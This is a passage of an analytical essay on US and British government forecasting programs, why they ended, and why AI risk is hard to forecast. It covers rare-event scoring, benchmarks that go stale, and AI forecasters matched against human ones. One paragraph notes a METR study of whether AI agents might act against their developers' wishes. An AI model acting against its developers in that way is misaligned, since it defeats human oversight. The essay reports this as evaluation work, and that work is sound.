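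That is an excellent score, but the question closed on January 1, 2023, when the year it asked about was already over. A question from Foretell's time was a harder test. It asked what share of the 2021 revenue of the five largest makers of chip-manufacturing equipment would come from China. It closed in April 2021, and the forecasters didn't learn the result until May 2022. The crowd gave a 44% probability to the correct range, 25% to 30%, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020). Its score was 0.43, compared with 0.80 for treating the five answers as equally likely. Despite its worse score, this forecast would have been more useful to an official deciding on export controls, because it was available eight months before the year ended.

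Using the small questions to answer the large one is harder. If the forecasters are right that between 5% and 10% of ASML's sales will go to the United States, American chipmakers might be falling behind, or they might be buying more machines than ever while chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea increase their orders even faster. The share alone isn't enough to tell which is true, and neither would settle who leads in AI.

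The initiative calls this last step recomposition. Managers, data analysts and subject experts discuss how the forecasts fit together, and the result may be a dashboard, a report or an index. The whole step depends on their judgment. Although the program scored the forecasts on ASML, nobody can score the conclusion about American competitiveness that the staff drew from them.

The choice of drivers also involves judgment. INFER's *Who is winning the AI race* (2022), published less than six weeks after the list of six drivers, divided a very similar question into three: research, human capital and technology. It used measures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both lists are reasonable, but an official could get a different overall impression from each, even if every forecast under both was accurate.

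Steven Rieber, who oversaw forecasting at IARPA, described a more rigorous way to connect the levels. Forecasters would estimate the chance that China will seize an island in the South China Sea by a certain date if it is becoming more aggressive, and also the chance if it isn't. Suppose their answers are 10% and 1%, and an official starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that China is becoming more aggressive. If China seizes an island, she can calculate a new probability:

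0.3 × 0.10 / (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.81

So she should raise her estimate from 30% to 81%. But if China doesn't seize an island, which is far more likely, the same calculation lowers her estimate only to 28%, so she will usually learn very little.

She would do better with a less dramatic signal. Suppose China has a 70% chance of expanding its naval patrols if it is becoming more aggressive and a 30% chance if it isn't. Her estimate should then rise to 50% if the patrols expand and fall to about 16% if they don't, so she learns something either way. This is a good reason to ask about things like sales and patrols as well as invasions, even though the questions look dull. But it works only if someone estimates both conditional probabilities, and the two archived questions on chip equipment asked only for unconditional ones.

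Decomposition, or breaking a broad policy question into precise ones, made Foretell and INFER more relevant than a list of unconnected questions would have been, and it let officials help choose the questions. The trade-off Tetlock described between precision and relevance remained, however. The precise questions were easier to connect to policy, but experts still had to judge the connection, and forecasting programs were supposed to test that kind of judgment.

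### RAND and the closure

Matheny became RAND's president in 2022, and INFER moved there in February 2024. The announcements of the move don't mention him, so it is unclear whether he was involved. RAND formally launched the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September as a center within its Global and Emerging Risks division. Cultivate Labs continued to help run the site. RAND's announcements don't name a funder for this stage.

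*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) reports 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year. The number of paid forecasters fell from 100 in 2022 to 85 in 2023 and 50 in 2024, which may reflect a smaller budget or stricter selection. The paid forecasters were consistently more accurate than the rest of the crowd, as ACE's superforecasters had been.

RAND's researchers had become an important audience alongside government officials. The initiative collected forecasts for RAND teams studying security in Africa, China's chip industry and Russian disinformation before the 2025 German election. It also worked for one unnamed government client on subjects that included economic crises and conflict in Syria. For 2025 it planned to serve more research teams and "government sponsors", so it presumably hoped agencies would pay for some of the work.

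Even inside RAND, people did not always use the forecasts. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* is an interview with two employees who did well in an in-house contest that ran from May to September. Joseph Matveyenko, who had the best accuracy score, said he hadn't yet used the initiative's forecasts directly in his research, though he had borrowed its methods. The other, Chris Adams, thought that questions about extremely unlikely events, such as one about Venezuela and Guyana, had little practical value. Yet the government client had wanted forecasts partly to understand unlikely events with severe consequences.

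The project on China's chip industry shows how difficult it was to combine research, scoring and policy. In 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a Chinese organization would produce a certain type of lithography machine that could process at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026. It also asked whether one would make or sell a more advanced type before 2030. Ying Yi Dang, the RAND fellow behind the questions, was studying the effect of American export controls and planned to compare the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's own analysts. The initiative didn't score either question for its leaderboard, because the people who wanted the forecasts were interested in a longer period than usual.

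RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026, compares the crowd with a group of experts using the Delphi method, in which people typically give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), the Delphi group was slightly more accurate. But the deadline for the more advanced machine was still more than three years away, so the advantage probably depends on a single yes-or-no question, which is far too little to show that experts forecast better than the crowd.

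By August 2026 RAND had shut the platform and left a read-only archive. RAND posted a notice there that the program "has concluded", but gave no date or reason and does not seem to have announced the closure anywhere else. The number of forecasts in 2024 was slightly above the average for the platform's seven seasons, so participation had not collapsed by then. RAND has published no comparable figures for 2025 or 2026.

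The archive covers all three hosts and lists totals of 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts, about as many forecasts as the ICPM had collected by 2018. Outsiders can check much more of the public platform's record than of the ICPM's. The archive shows the outcome of each of the 298 scored questions and a chart of the crowd's forecast over time, so anyone could calculate the crowd's accuracy.

They can't see individual forecasts, so they can't test whether a better algorithm would have improved the combined forecasts. The forecasters also wrote 183,752 explanations, about nine for every ten forecasts, which are no longer available. RAND may have kept them, but the notice lists only the questions and the leaderboards as preserved.

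## Which explanations fit the wider set of programs

The evidence so far suggests that PAM ended because it involved betting with real money, and that the ICPM ended because it had no owner. But two cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Five less famous programs help test these explanations because they combined the same features in different ways. Two of them forecast wars and coups for years without a scandal, and another paid cash prizes for accurate forecasts.

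### Forecasting wars and coups without a crowd

The oldest of these programs is the Political Instability Task Force. The CIA created it in 1994, at the request of a senior Clinton administration official, to find out which conditions are associated with the collapse of governments. Its researchers collected hundreds of economic, social and political indicators for each country in each year since 1955, rather than polling people. They also recorded when each country suffered a revolutionary war, an ethnic war, a genocide or the fall of its regime, then looked for indicators associated with these crises. They found that partial democracies with little foreign trade and high infant mortality were most at risk of revolution.

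The task force's models would have predicted more than 85% of the major crises between 1990 and 1997. That figure doesn't count false alarms. Suppose 3 countries in 100 are about to have a crisis, and a model flags 85% of those but also 15% of the other 97. It will flag about 17 countries, of which only two or three will have a crisis. Such a model is good enough for a watch list, but an official couldn't treat a flag as a prediction of collapse.

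The task force has survived a change of host. George Mason University hosted its data and analysis until 2012, and the university's *Political Instability Task Force* directs readers to the Center for Systemic Peace for later work. In June 2022, Ciocca and colleagues described the task force as ongoing. In April 2023 it was sponsoring a new dataset of political events, according to *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (2023). But updates to its worldwide record of atrocities have stopped "for the time being", according to Parus Analytics' *Political Instability Task Force Worldwide Atrocities Dataset*. The task force may well still be running, but there are few recent public signs of it.

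DARPA's Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which dates from 2008, also worked without a crowd. Software read news stories and recorded each event as who did what to whom. Statistical models and simulations then forecast crises. *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, by the contractor Lockheed Martin, presents it as a tool to help combatant commanders, the officers who lead US forces in each region, decide where to send resources.

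In June 2012 Paraguay's parliament suddenly removed the president. *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from the military technology association AFCEA, reports that intelligence analysts had forecast a possible domestic political crisis there three months earlier, and it credits ICEWS with the ability to make such forecasts. Like Cosmic Bazaar's warning about Mozambique, this is one success that people picked out afterward, so it is weak evidence of how often the system was wrong.

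ICEWS was expensive. A post on the NYU Center for Data Science site estimated that it had cost about as much as the National Science Foundation spent on all research in international relations and comparative politics over the same years. The post celebrated the public release of the system's event data in March 2015.

Ciocca and colleagues say ICEWS shut down in 2018, but that may have been when a contract or DARPA's part in it ended. *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (2022) names the Office of Naval Research as a second sponsor, and the public data continued until April 11, 2023, apart from a break of several months from late 2019. The Political Instability Task Force was sponsoring its successor, POLECAT. *POLECAT Documentation* describes a system that processes news in seven languages and posts new data every week. The latest trace of it is in *Toward Better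 Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026), which uses its data up to July 2024. ICEWS ended, but a program with an operating sponsor took over part of its work.

### Three more research programs at IARPA

In 2013 IARPA started Forecasting Science and Technology, or ForeST, to track advances that might lead to new weapons or to biological and cyber threats. George Mason University ran its main market, SciCast. Traders used play money and could bet on combinations of events, as PAM's designers had wanted. The program ended in 2015, and no agency is known to have taken over the market.

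The Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested whether people and machines could forecast better together. IARPA invited bids in 2016 and chose two main contractors, Raytheon BBN and a research institute at the University of Southern California, with the nonprofit MITRE as a tester. The research took nearly three years and finished in May 2020. According to IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, accuracy was 10% higher than that of the best systems that used only human forecasts. This was less than the 50% gain that ACE had demanded of its teams, but ACE measured its gains against a plain average. If the later baseline already included ACE's improvements, another 10% was a respectable result.

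Alongside this competition, IARPA ran the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge for the public. ODNI's *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2018) offered $200,000 in prizes over seven months. Contestants received a live stream of forecasts from a human crowd, which they could combine with other data to produce better forecasts of elections, disease outbreaks and economic figures. They answered the same questions as the professional teams. IARPA wanted to know whether hobbyists could compete with well-funded researchers. Ciocca and colleagues say the challenge ended in 2018, but Intelligence Community News' *Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge* lists a March 2020 announcement of the winners of a second round.

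### Ten programs compared

In the table, "real money" means pay or prizes for forecasting, excluding small payments for volunteers' time. A sponsor is "under attack" if Congress was trying to cut off or close the office in charge. A "named user" is someone outside the research team who was supposed to use the forecasts. An "operating budget" is continuing money from an office that used the forecasts, not research funds or grants. Several entries are judgments based on incomplete public records.

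| Program | Real money | Public | Violent subjects | Sponsor under attack | Named user | Operating budget | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Instability Task Force, from 1994 | No | Partly | Yes | No | CIA, senior officials | Apparently | None known |
| PAM, 2001–2003 | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | No | No | Cancelled under attack |
| ICEWS, 2008–2023 | No | Data from 2015 | Yes | No | Combatant commanders | Unclear | Successor took over |
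| ICPM, 2010–2020 | No | No | Some | No | National Intelligence Council, for a time | No | Funding lapsed |
| ACE, 2010–2015 | No | Yes | Some | No | No | No | Finished on schedule |
| ForeST and SciCast, 2013–2015 | No | Yes | Few | No | None known | No | Research program ended |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 2016–2020 | None known | Yes | Probably some | No | None known | No | Research finished |
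| Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge, 2018–2020 | Prizes | Yes | Probably some | No | None known | No | Ended after two rounds |
| Cosmic Bazaar, from 2020 | No | Partly | Some | No | British officials | Apparently | Unknown; active in 2023 |
| Foretell, INFER and RAND, 2020–2026 | Pay for selected forecasters | Yes | Some | No | RAND teams, one government client | No | Closed by its host |

At most two of the ten, the task force and Cosmic Bazaar, are still running.

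### Explanations for the sudden cancellation

The real-money explanation fits PAM's cancellation well, since Senator Dorgan's main complaint was that people could profit from killings. It fits the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge less well. IARPA offered four times as much in prizes as PAM's designers had budgeted for losses to traders, and its press release announcing the prizes mentioned disease outbreaks, but no comparable outcry followed.

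The difference is probably in what people were paid for. A contestant needed a method that did well on many questions over seven months, so nobody stood to gain much from a single outbreak. In PAM, a trader could have held a contract that paid out if a particular king died. Paying forecasters was therefore dangerous when the money depended on one violent event, but a sponsor can reward accuracy without tying payment to such an event.

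Violent subject matter doesn't explain much unless people were also betting money on it. The senators read out violent examples in 2003, but the Political Instability Task Force has studied genocide and civil war since 1994 and even had its record of atrocities posted online. A harmless subject didn't keep SciCast going either, as it collected forecasts about science and lasted two years.

The evidence that secrecy helped programs last is mixed. PAM's critics drew their material from its public website, and the ICPM, which had no such website, ran for ten years. But ACE recruited thousands of volunteers in public without a scandal. Ciocca and colleagues list two other IARPA programs that allow a closer comparison. Open Source Indicators, from 2012 to 2015, used public data to anticipate riots, epidemics and political crises. Mercury, a classified program from 2015 to 2019, tried to do something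 similar with intercepted communications. They lasted about three and four years respectively, much as one would expect of any IARPA program, so secrecy doesn't seem to have made much difference to how long they ran.

An unpopular sponsor is the hardest of these explanations to dismiss. PAM's sponsor was John Poindexter's office at DARPA, and the Senate had already voted to end that office's funding when Dorgan and Wyden found the market. No other program in the table had a sponsor in that position. Two components of Total Information Awareness, the same office's surveillance project, don't fit this explanation, because they reportedly survived by moving to another research body. DARPA as a whole wasn't the problem, because five years after PAM it was paying for ICEWS, which forecast instability in many of the same countries.

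PAM had all four features, and it is the only program here that politicians brought down in public. One case can't show which of the features were necessary, and no government has tried real-money bets on assassinations under a popular sponsor, or a play-money market run by Poindexter. Most plausibly, the chance to profit from deaths gave the senators an accusation that needed no explanation, and the long fight over the office left officials with little reason to answer it. The other programs show only that a program can survive violent questions and a public website when nobody can profit from a death.

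### Explanations for the slow endings

Accuracy and ownership are better candidates for explaining why the ICPM lapsed. None of those four features can explain it, because the ICPM used points, it was secret, and Congress wasn't trying to close its sponsor.

Accuracy decided which teams kept their funding in ACE, where IARPA dropped the other university teams after the Good Judgment Project's forecasts proved far more accurate than theirs. But no operating office adopted the project's methods, even though they had also produced more accurate forecasts than the classified market. PAM provides no evidence on this point because it never produced a forecast. Accuracy seems to matter to a research sponsor, which has set a target and can see who met it, and much less to an agency that hasn't asked for the forecasts.

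The lack of an owner is the explanation that best fits the ICPM, since the National Intelligence Council gave the market back and IARPA didn't think it should run a finished product. The Political Instability Task Force also supports this explanation, because it had an owner from the start and outlasted its first host. A senior official wanted the study before it existed, and an agency with its own analysts commissioned it.

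This explanation risks being circular. If an owner is whoever keeps paying, every program that ends has lost its owner by definition. A fairer test is whether an office that would use the forecasts had asked for them at the start. The task force passes this test, and Cosmic Bazaar apparently does too, because the office responsible for improving British analysis ran it. ACE and SciCast fail because they began as research.

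Having an owner improves a program's chances but can't guarantee its survival. ICEWS fits this explanation only partly, because it had named users from early on and still ended, although its successor took over some of the work. RAND's platform also had an institutional home and at least one government client when it closed. An operating office can itself be eliminated. In July 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio eliminated a State Department bureau that used data to anticipate conflicts, as part of a reorganization.

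The comparison is also weaker than its ten rows suggest. Five of the programs belonged to IARPA, which plans for most of its work to end within a few years, so they are closer to one test than to five independent ones. The task force also differs from the crowd programs in more than ownership. A few researchers with a database can keep it going, while a prediction poll needs hundreds of people to return every week, which may partly explain why the task force has lasted so long.

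### How often research passes into use

Forecasting programs might have met special resistance because analysts dislike being scored. Testing that explanation requires knowing how often any defense research passes into regular use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to measure this for DARPA. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO's report, covered 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO couldn't give a reliable success rate because DARPA defined and recorded success inconsistently.

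For example, DARPA counted a project on biofouling, the growth of marine life on ships' hulls, as a success because it had led to further development, while GAO counted it as a failure because its funding had ended, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015). ICEWS would also be hard to classify. Analysts seem to have used it, but its later sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, is also a research office.

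The share of DARPA programs that reached the field can still be estimated very roughly. A 2001 Potomac Institute study for DARPA, which called the agency's record excellent, counted more than 120 products or technologies that had reached fielded systems in forty years. That is about three a year overall and five a year in the last decade it covered. The 150 programs in GAO's review come to 30 a year. If DARPA was finishing programs at that pace in the 1990s, about one in six reached the field. The two figures come from different periods, and one program can yield several products, so the true share could easily be half or double that.

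Seven programs in the table began with research money from DARPA or IARPA, and ICEWS is the only one that clearly reached outside users and left a working successor. One in seven is close to the rough rate. The sample is too small to rule out special resistance to forecasting, but the slow endings can be explained without it.

Other parts of the Defense Department do much better. In a 2013 report, GAO reviewed programs whose whole purpose is to move technology into use. The programs reported that over 70% of their projects had made that transition, though about a quarter of the projects had gone only to places such as test centers for more work, and most of the programs didn't check what happened later. These programs also pick projects that military users already want, while DARPA takes on riskier ideas, so the gap between 70% and one in six probably has a lot to do with which projects get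 chosen.

GAO's closer look at ten DARPA programs supports the same conclusion. The two factors that mattered most for success were military or commercial demand and a link to a subject of lasting interest to DARPA. Both were usually visible when a program began. GAO recommended that DARPA review its technology handover plans at regular milestones, but the Defense Department declined, and in 2018 DARPA said it planned no further action.

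IARPA clearly had a lasting interest in forecasting. It paid for SciCast while ACE was still running, and later for the hybrid competition and the public challenge. It also ran FOCUS, a program on how history might have gone differently, which it tested by having hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. Each project addressed a new research question, as one would expect from a research agency, but no office outside IARPA seems to have been waiting for the answer.

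Ciocca and colleagues blame the stalled programs on the lack of a clear user, a product that officials can't see or touch, and the "valley of death", the gap that opens when buyers want a more finished technology than researchers will pay to develop. The lack of a clear user fits the wider set of programs best. Intangibility fits less well because the task force's product is as intangible as a market price, and it has lasted. The valley of death describes the ICPM poorly, since the ICPM was finished enough to use but had no office to pay for it.

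Even if the senators had never found its website, PAM would probably have reached the same point by March 2005, the latest date its research money was due to run out.

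## Why AI risk is hard for a government program to forecast

Even with a budget and an official who wanted forecasts of AI risk, an agency would be asking for something that none of the earlier programs had shown they could do. ACE's questions mostly closed within months and were about public events whose past frequency forecasters could often look up. Forecasters have no such record for a question like whether an AI system will cause a disaster that kills 1,000 people by 2035, and the program that asks it will probably have ended before they learn the answer.

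### Scoring rare events

Many of the AI disasters that worry officials are unlikely in any one year, and scores are bad at separating good forecasts of unlikely events from mediocre ones. Suppose a certain kind of accident has a 1% chance of happening in each of many separate cases. One forecaster always says 1%. Another always says 3%, so he triples the risk. By the simple Brier score, he does slightly worse whenever nothing happens (0.0009 against her 0.0001) and better whenever there is an accident (0.9409 against her 0.9801). Her average lead per question is:

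0.99 × 0.0008 − 0.01 × 0.0392 = 0.0004

That lead varies from one question to the next with a standard deviation of about 0.004, ten times its average size. For her average lead to reach twice its standard error, a common rough test for telling skill from luck, the program needs this many questions:

(2 × 0.00398 / 0.0004)² ≈ 396

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an accident at 1% and another puts it at 3%. To tell which of them is right, a program needs about 400 independent questions of this kind. If the true chance is 1%, about four of the 400 should end in an accident, and the first forecaster finishes ahead if fewer than eight do. About one time in twenty, eight or more will, and she will lose her lead despite being right. If the true chance is 3%, the results vary more and the program needs nearly 1,200 questions. Using a logarithmic score raises the number needed in the first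 case to about 580.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative and its predecessors scored 298 questions in seven seasons. At that pace, a program that asked only about independent 1% risks would need more than nine seasons to reach 400 questions, and most of the questions on RAND's platform were about other things. AI accidents probably wouldn't be independent, since a flaw in one widely used model could cause several at once. If the questions came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between the outcomes in each group, the program would need about 1,100 questions.

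Scoring can still catch large errors. A forecaster who says 30% for a series of 1% risks will score badly within a handful of questions. But the difference between 1% and 3% can matter a great deal to an official. A $20 million safeguard that would prevent a $1 billion disaster is worth buying if the disaster's probability is 3%, but not if it is 1%.

### Judging distant forecasts by near ones

A program could try to get around this by scoring people on questions that resolve soon and relying on the top scorers for the longer-term ones. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, collected the data to test that idea. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that ran from June to October. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate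 change, some reaching to 2100, and tried to persuade one another.

When the institute first scored the results, only 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The next group is due in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. If a sponsor had paid for the tournament on ACE's four-year schedule, the funding would have ended before most of the answers were known.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

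| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top AI score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top AI score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This is weaker evidence for trusting the experts than it looks. The four outcomes all depended on how fast AI improved, so they amount to little more than one test. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, because both also made mistakes in other fields, such as expecting green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

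The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. A larger set of questions might reveal a link, but for now a government program couldn't settle an argument about long-term AI risk by checking who had the better short-term record.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

The institute set up a standing panel in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. Earlier surveys mostly questioned a new group each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. It is hard to tell whether people had learned something between the two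 surveys or were still placing the event a couple of decades ahead, as forecasters have long tended to do. A panel that questions the same people repeatedly can show who changed their minds and whether they were right to.

So far, the panel's members have mostly forecast slower progress than has occurred. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with events in October 2026. His own forecasts in the table were higher than those of most other members.

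| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take | 3 hours (most members) | Reached in April 2026 |
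| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest misses were in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve something like a Millennium problem, one of a short list of famous open questions. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. A few months earlier, the best human and AI forecasters had put the chance of that happening in 2026 at 5%, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

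Some forecasts instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described a very rapid takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

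Forecasters underestimated what AI could do on tests and how much money it would make, but they were about right on its wider economic effects. It isn't clear whether AI risk is more like test results and revenue or more like those wider effects. A disaster requires a capable system, but it also depends on who uses the system and how well the safeguards work, and almost none of the scored forecasts covered use or safeguards.

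### Questions that go stale

FrontierMath shows how quickly a good forecasting question can become useless. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has 50 research problems that can take experts weeks to solve. When the research group Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro then set a record of 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The top FrontierMath score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd.

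The test also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. If a program had asked in July 2025 for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2026, its staff would have had to decide whether the corrected test still counted. From September, officials would have learned little from the forecasts about further progress, because the score had almost no room left to rise. RAND's study of Chinese lithography drew on questions asked in 2024 but came out in May 2026, and the top FrontierMath score more than doubled in less time than that.

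Measures without a maximum score can fail too. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast how long a software task, measured in hours of human work, the best model would complete half the time at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance to the range from 15 to 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the evaluators had so few very long tasks that their 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a wider range than the one she had forecast.

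METR is a nonprofit that estimates how long AI can work unaided. Its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures on real work inside two companies. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The answer to a forecasting question about how long AI can work unaided could therefore depend on whose data the resolution criteria name.

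Concepts are even harder to define. The 2022 tournament's test for whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2030 was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that it does. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The test is clear and checkable, but forecasters had to predict one man's opinion, whereas an official planning for AGI wants a forecast of the technology.

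### Evidence inside the companies

In ACE, volunteers using public information beat a classified prediction market. Forecasters of AI are worse off because companies keep much of the best evidence private, including their unreleased models and how much of their research AI now does.

METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic in 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80%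 of the speed-up.

METR's main calculation used an index of many benchmark scores and gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including unreleased models raised the central estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But it also weakened the argument, which someone who saw only the public models could make, that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

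Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its broadest conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. Mowshowitz points out that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. A forecaster would need that analysis to judge whether the faster pace will last.

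Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions it notes, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Evidence about misbehavior is presumably less useful to a competitor than evidence about how to train models faster.

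A company's public statements are a poor substitute for access to its internal information. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

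Even a simple question about AI risk could be hard to resolve. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote on November 6 that the company seemed to have crossed it already. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic had said only that it might cross the threshold imminently. The policy counts speed-ups the company expects as well as those it has observed, which leaves room for judgment. A program that had asked whether Anthropic would cross the threshold by November 8 would have had to choose between Cotra's reading and the company's.

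### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts of AI risk go to the governments and companies that can change the risk, whereas a published forecast of a coup in a distant country seldom affects the plotters. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns that predictions can influence officials and markets and so help bring about what they predict. For instance, a forecast that a rival country is about to build a dangerous system might persuade a government to race that country to build it.

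A warning can also prevent the event, which worsens the forecaster's score. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a power grid has a 20% chance of happening, a forecaster says so, and the government's response cuts the chance to 5%. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is now 0.07, while someone who had said 5% all along would expect 0.0475. She will probably score worse than that person even though her forecast was right and useful.

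The program could instead ask forecasters how likely an attack is if the government does nothing. But once the government acts, nobody can find out what would have happened, so the program has to void the question and can score only the warnings that officials ignored.

Some forecasts are also dangerous to publish. A public ranking of the most likely ways to misuse AI would interest anyone planning to do so. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for tournaments on threats to humanity, lists managing such information as one of its main tasks.

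### AI systems against skilled forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters themselves. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical one as an ordinary large model with added software that leads it through a long research process before it answers.

The most trustworthy tests are live, with everyone forecasting before the outcome is known. The forecasting site Metaculus has run a series of these tests, in which a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, answers the same questions as a team of the best bots. In the spring of 2026 both teams answered 99 questions, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. The table gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the Pros, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

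| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros have never lost to the bots, but the last two results are too close to show that the Pros were better. Metaculus gives the spring score a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a small lead. The best human forecasters are still hard to beat individually. Nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer.

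Bots also held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus competition in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but he had written a year earlier that the machines couldn't compete.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench keeps testing AI models on new questions, but its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute used statistics to extend the comparison to newer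 questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to using the old human forecasts as the baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, and the institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall.

About half the test's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including RAND's. Forecasters see the current price on these questions, and Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or machine, had reliably beaten it. A forecaster could therefore have earned a very good score by copying the price. The Metaculus results are better evidence that AI has roughly caught up.

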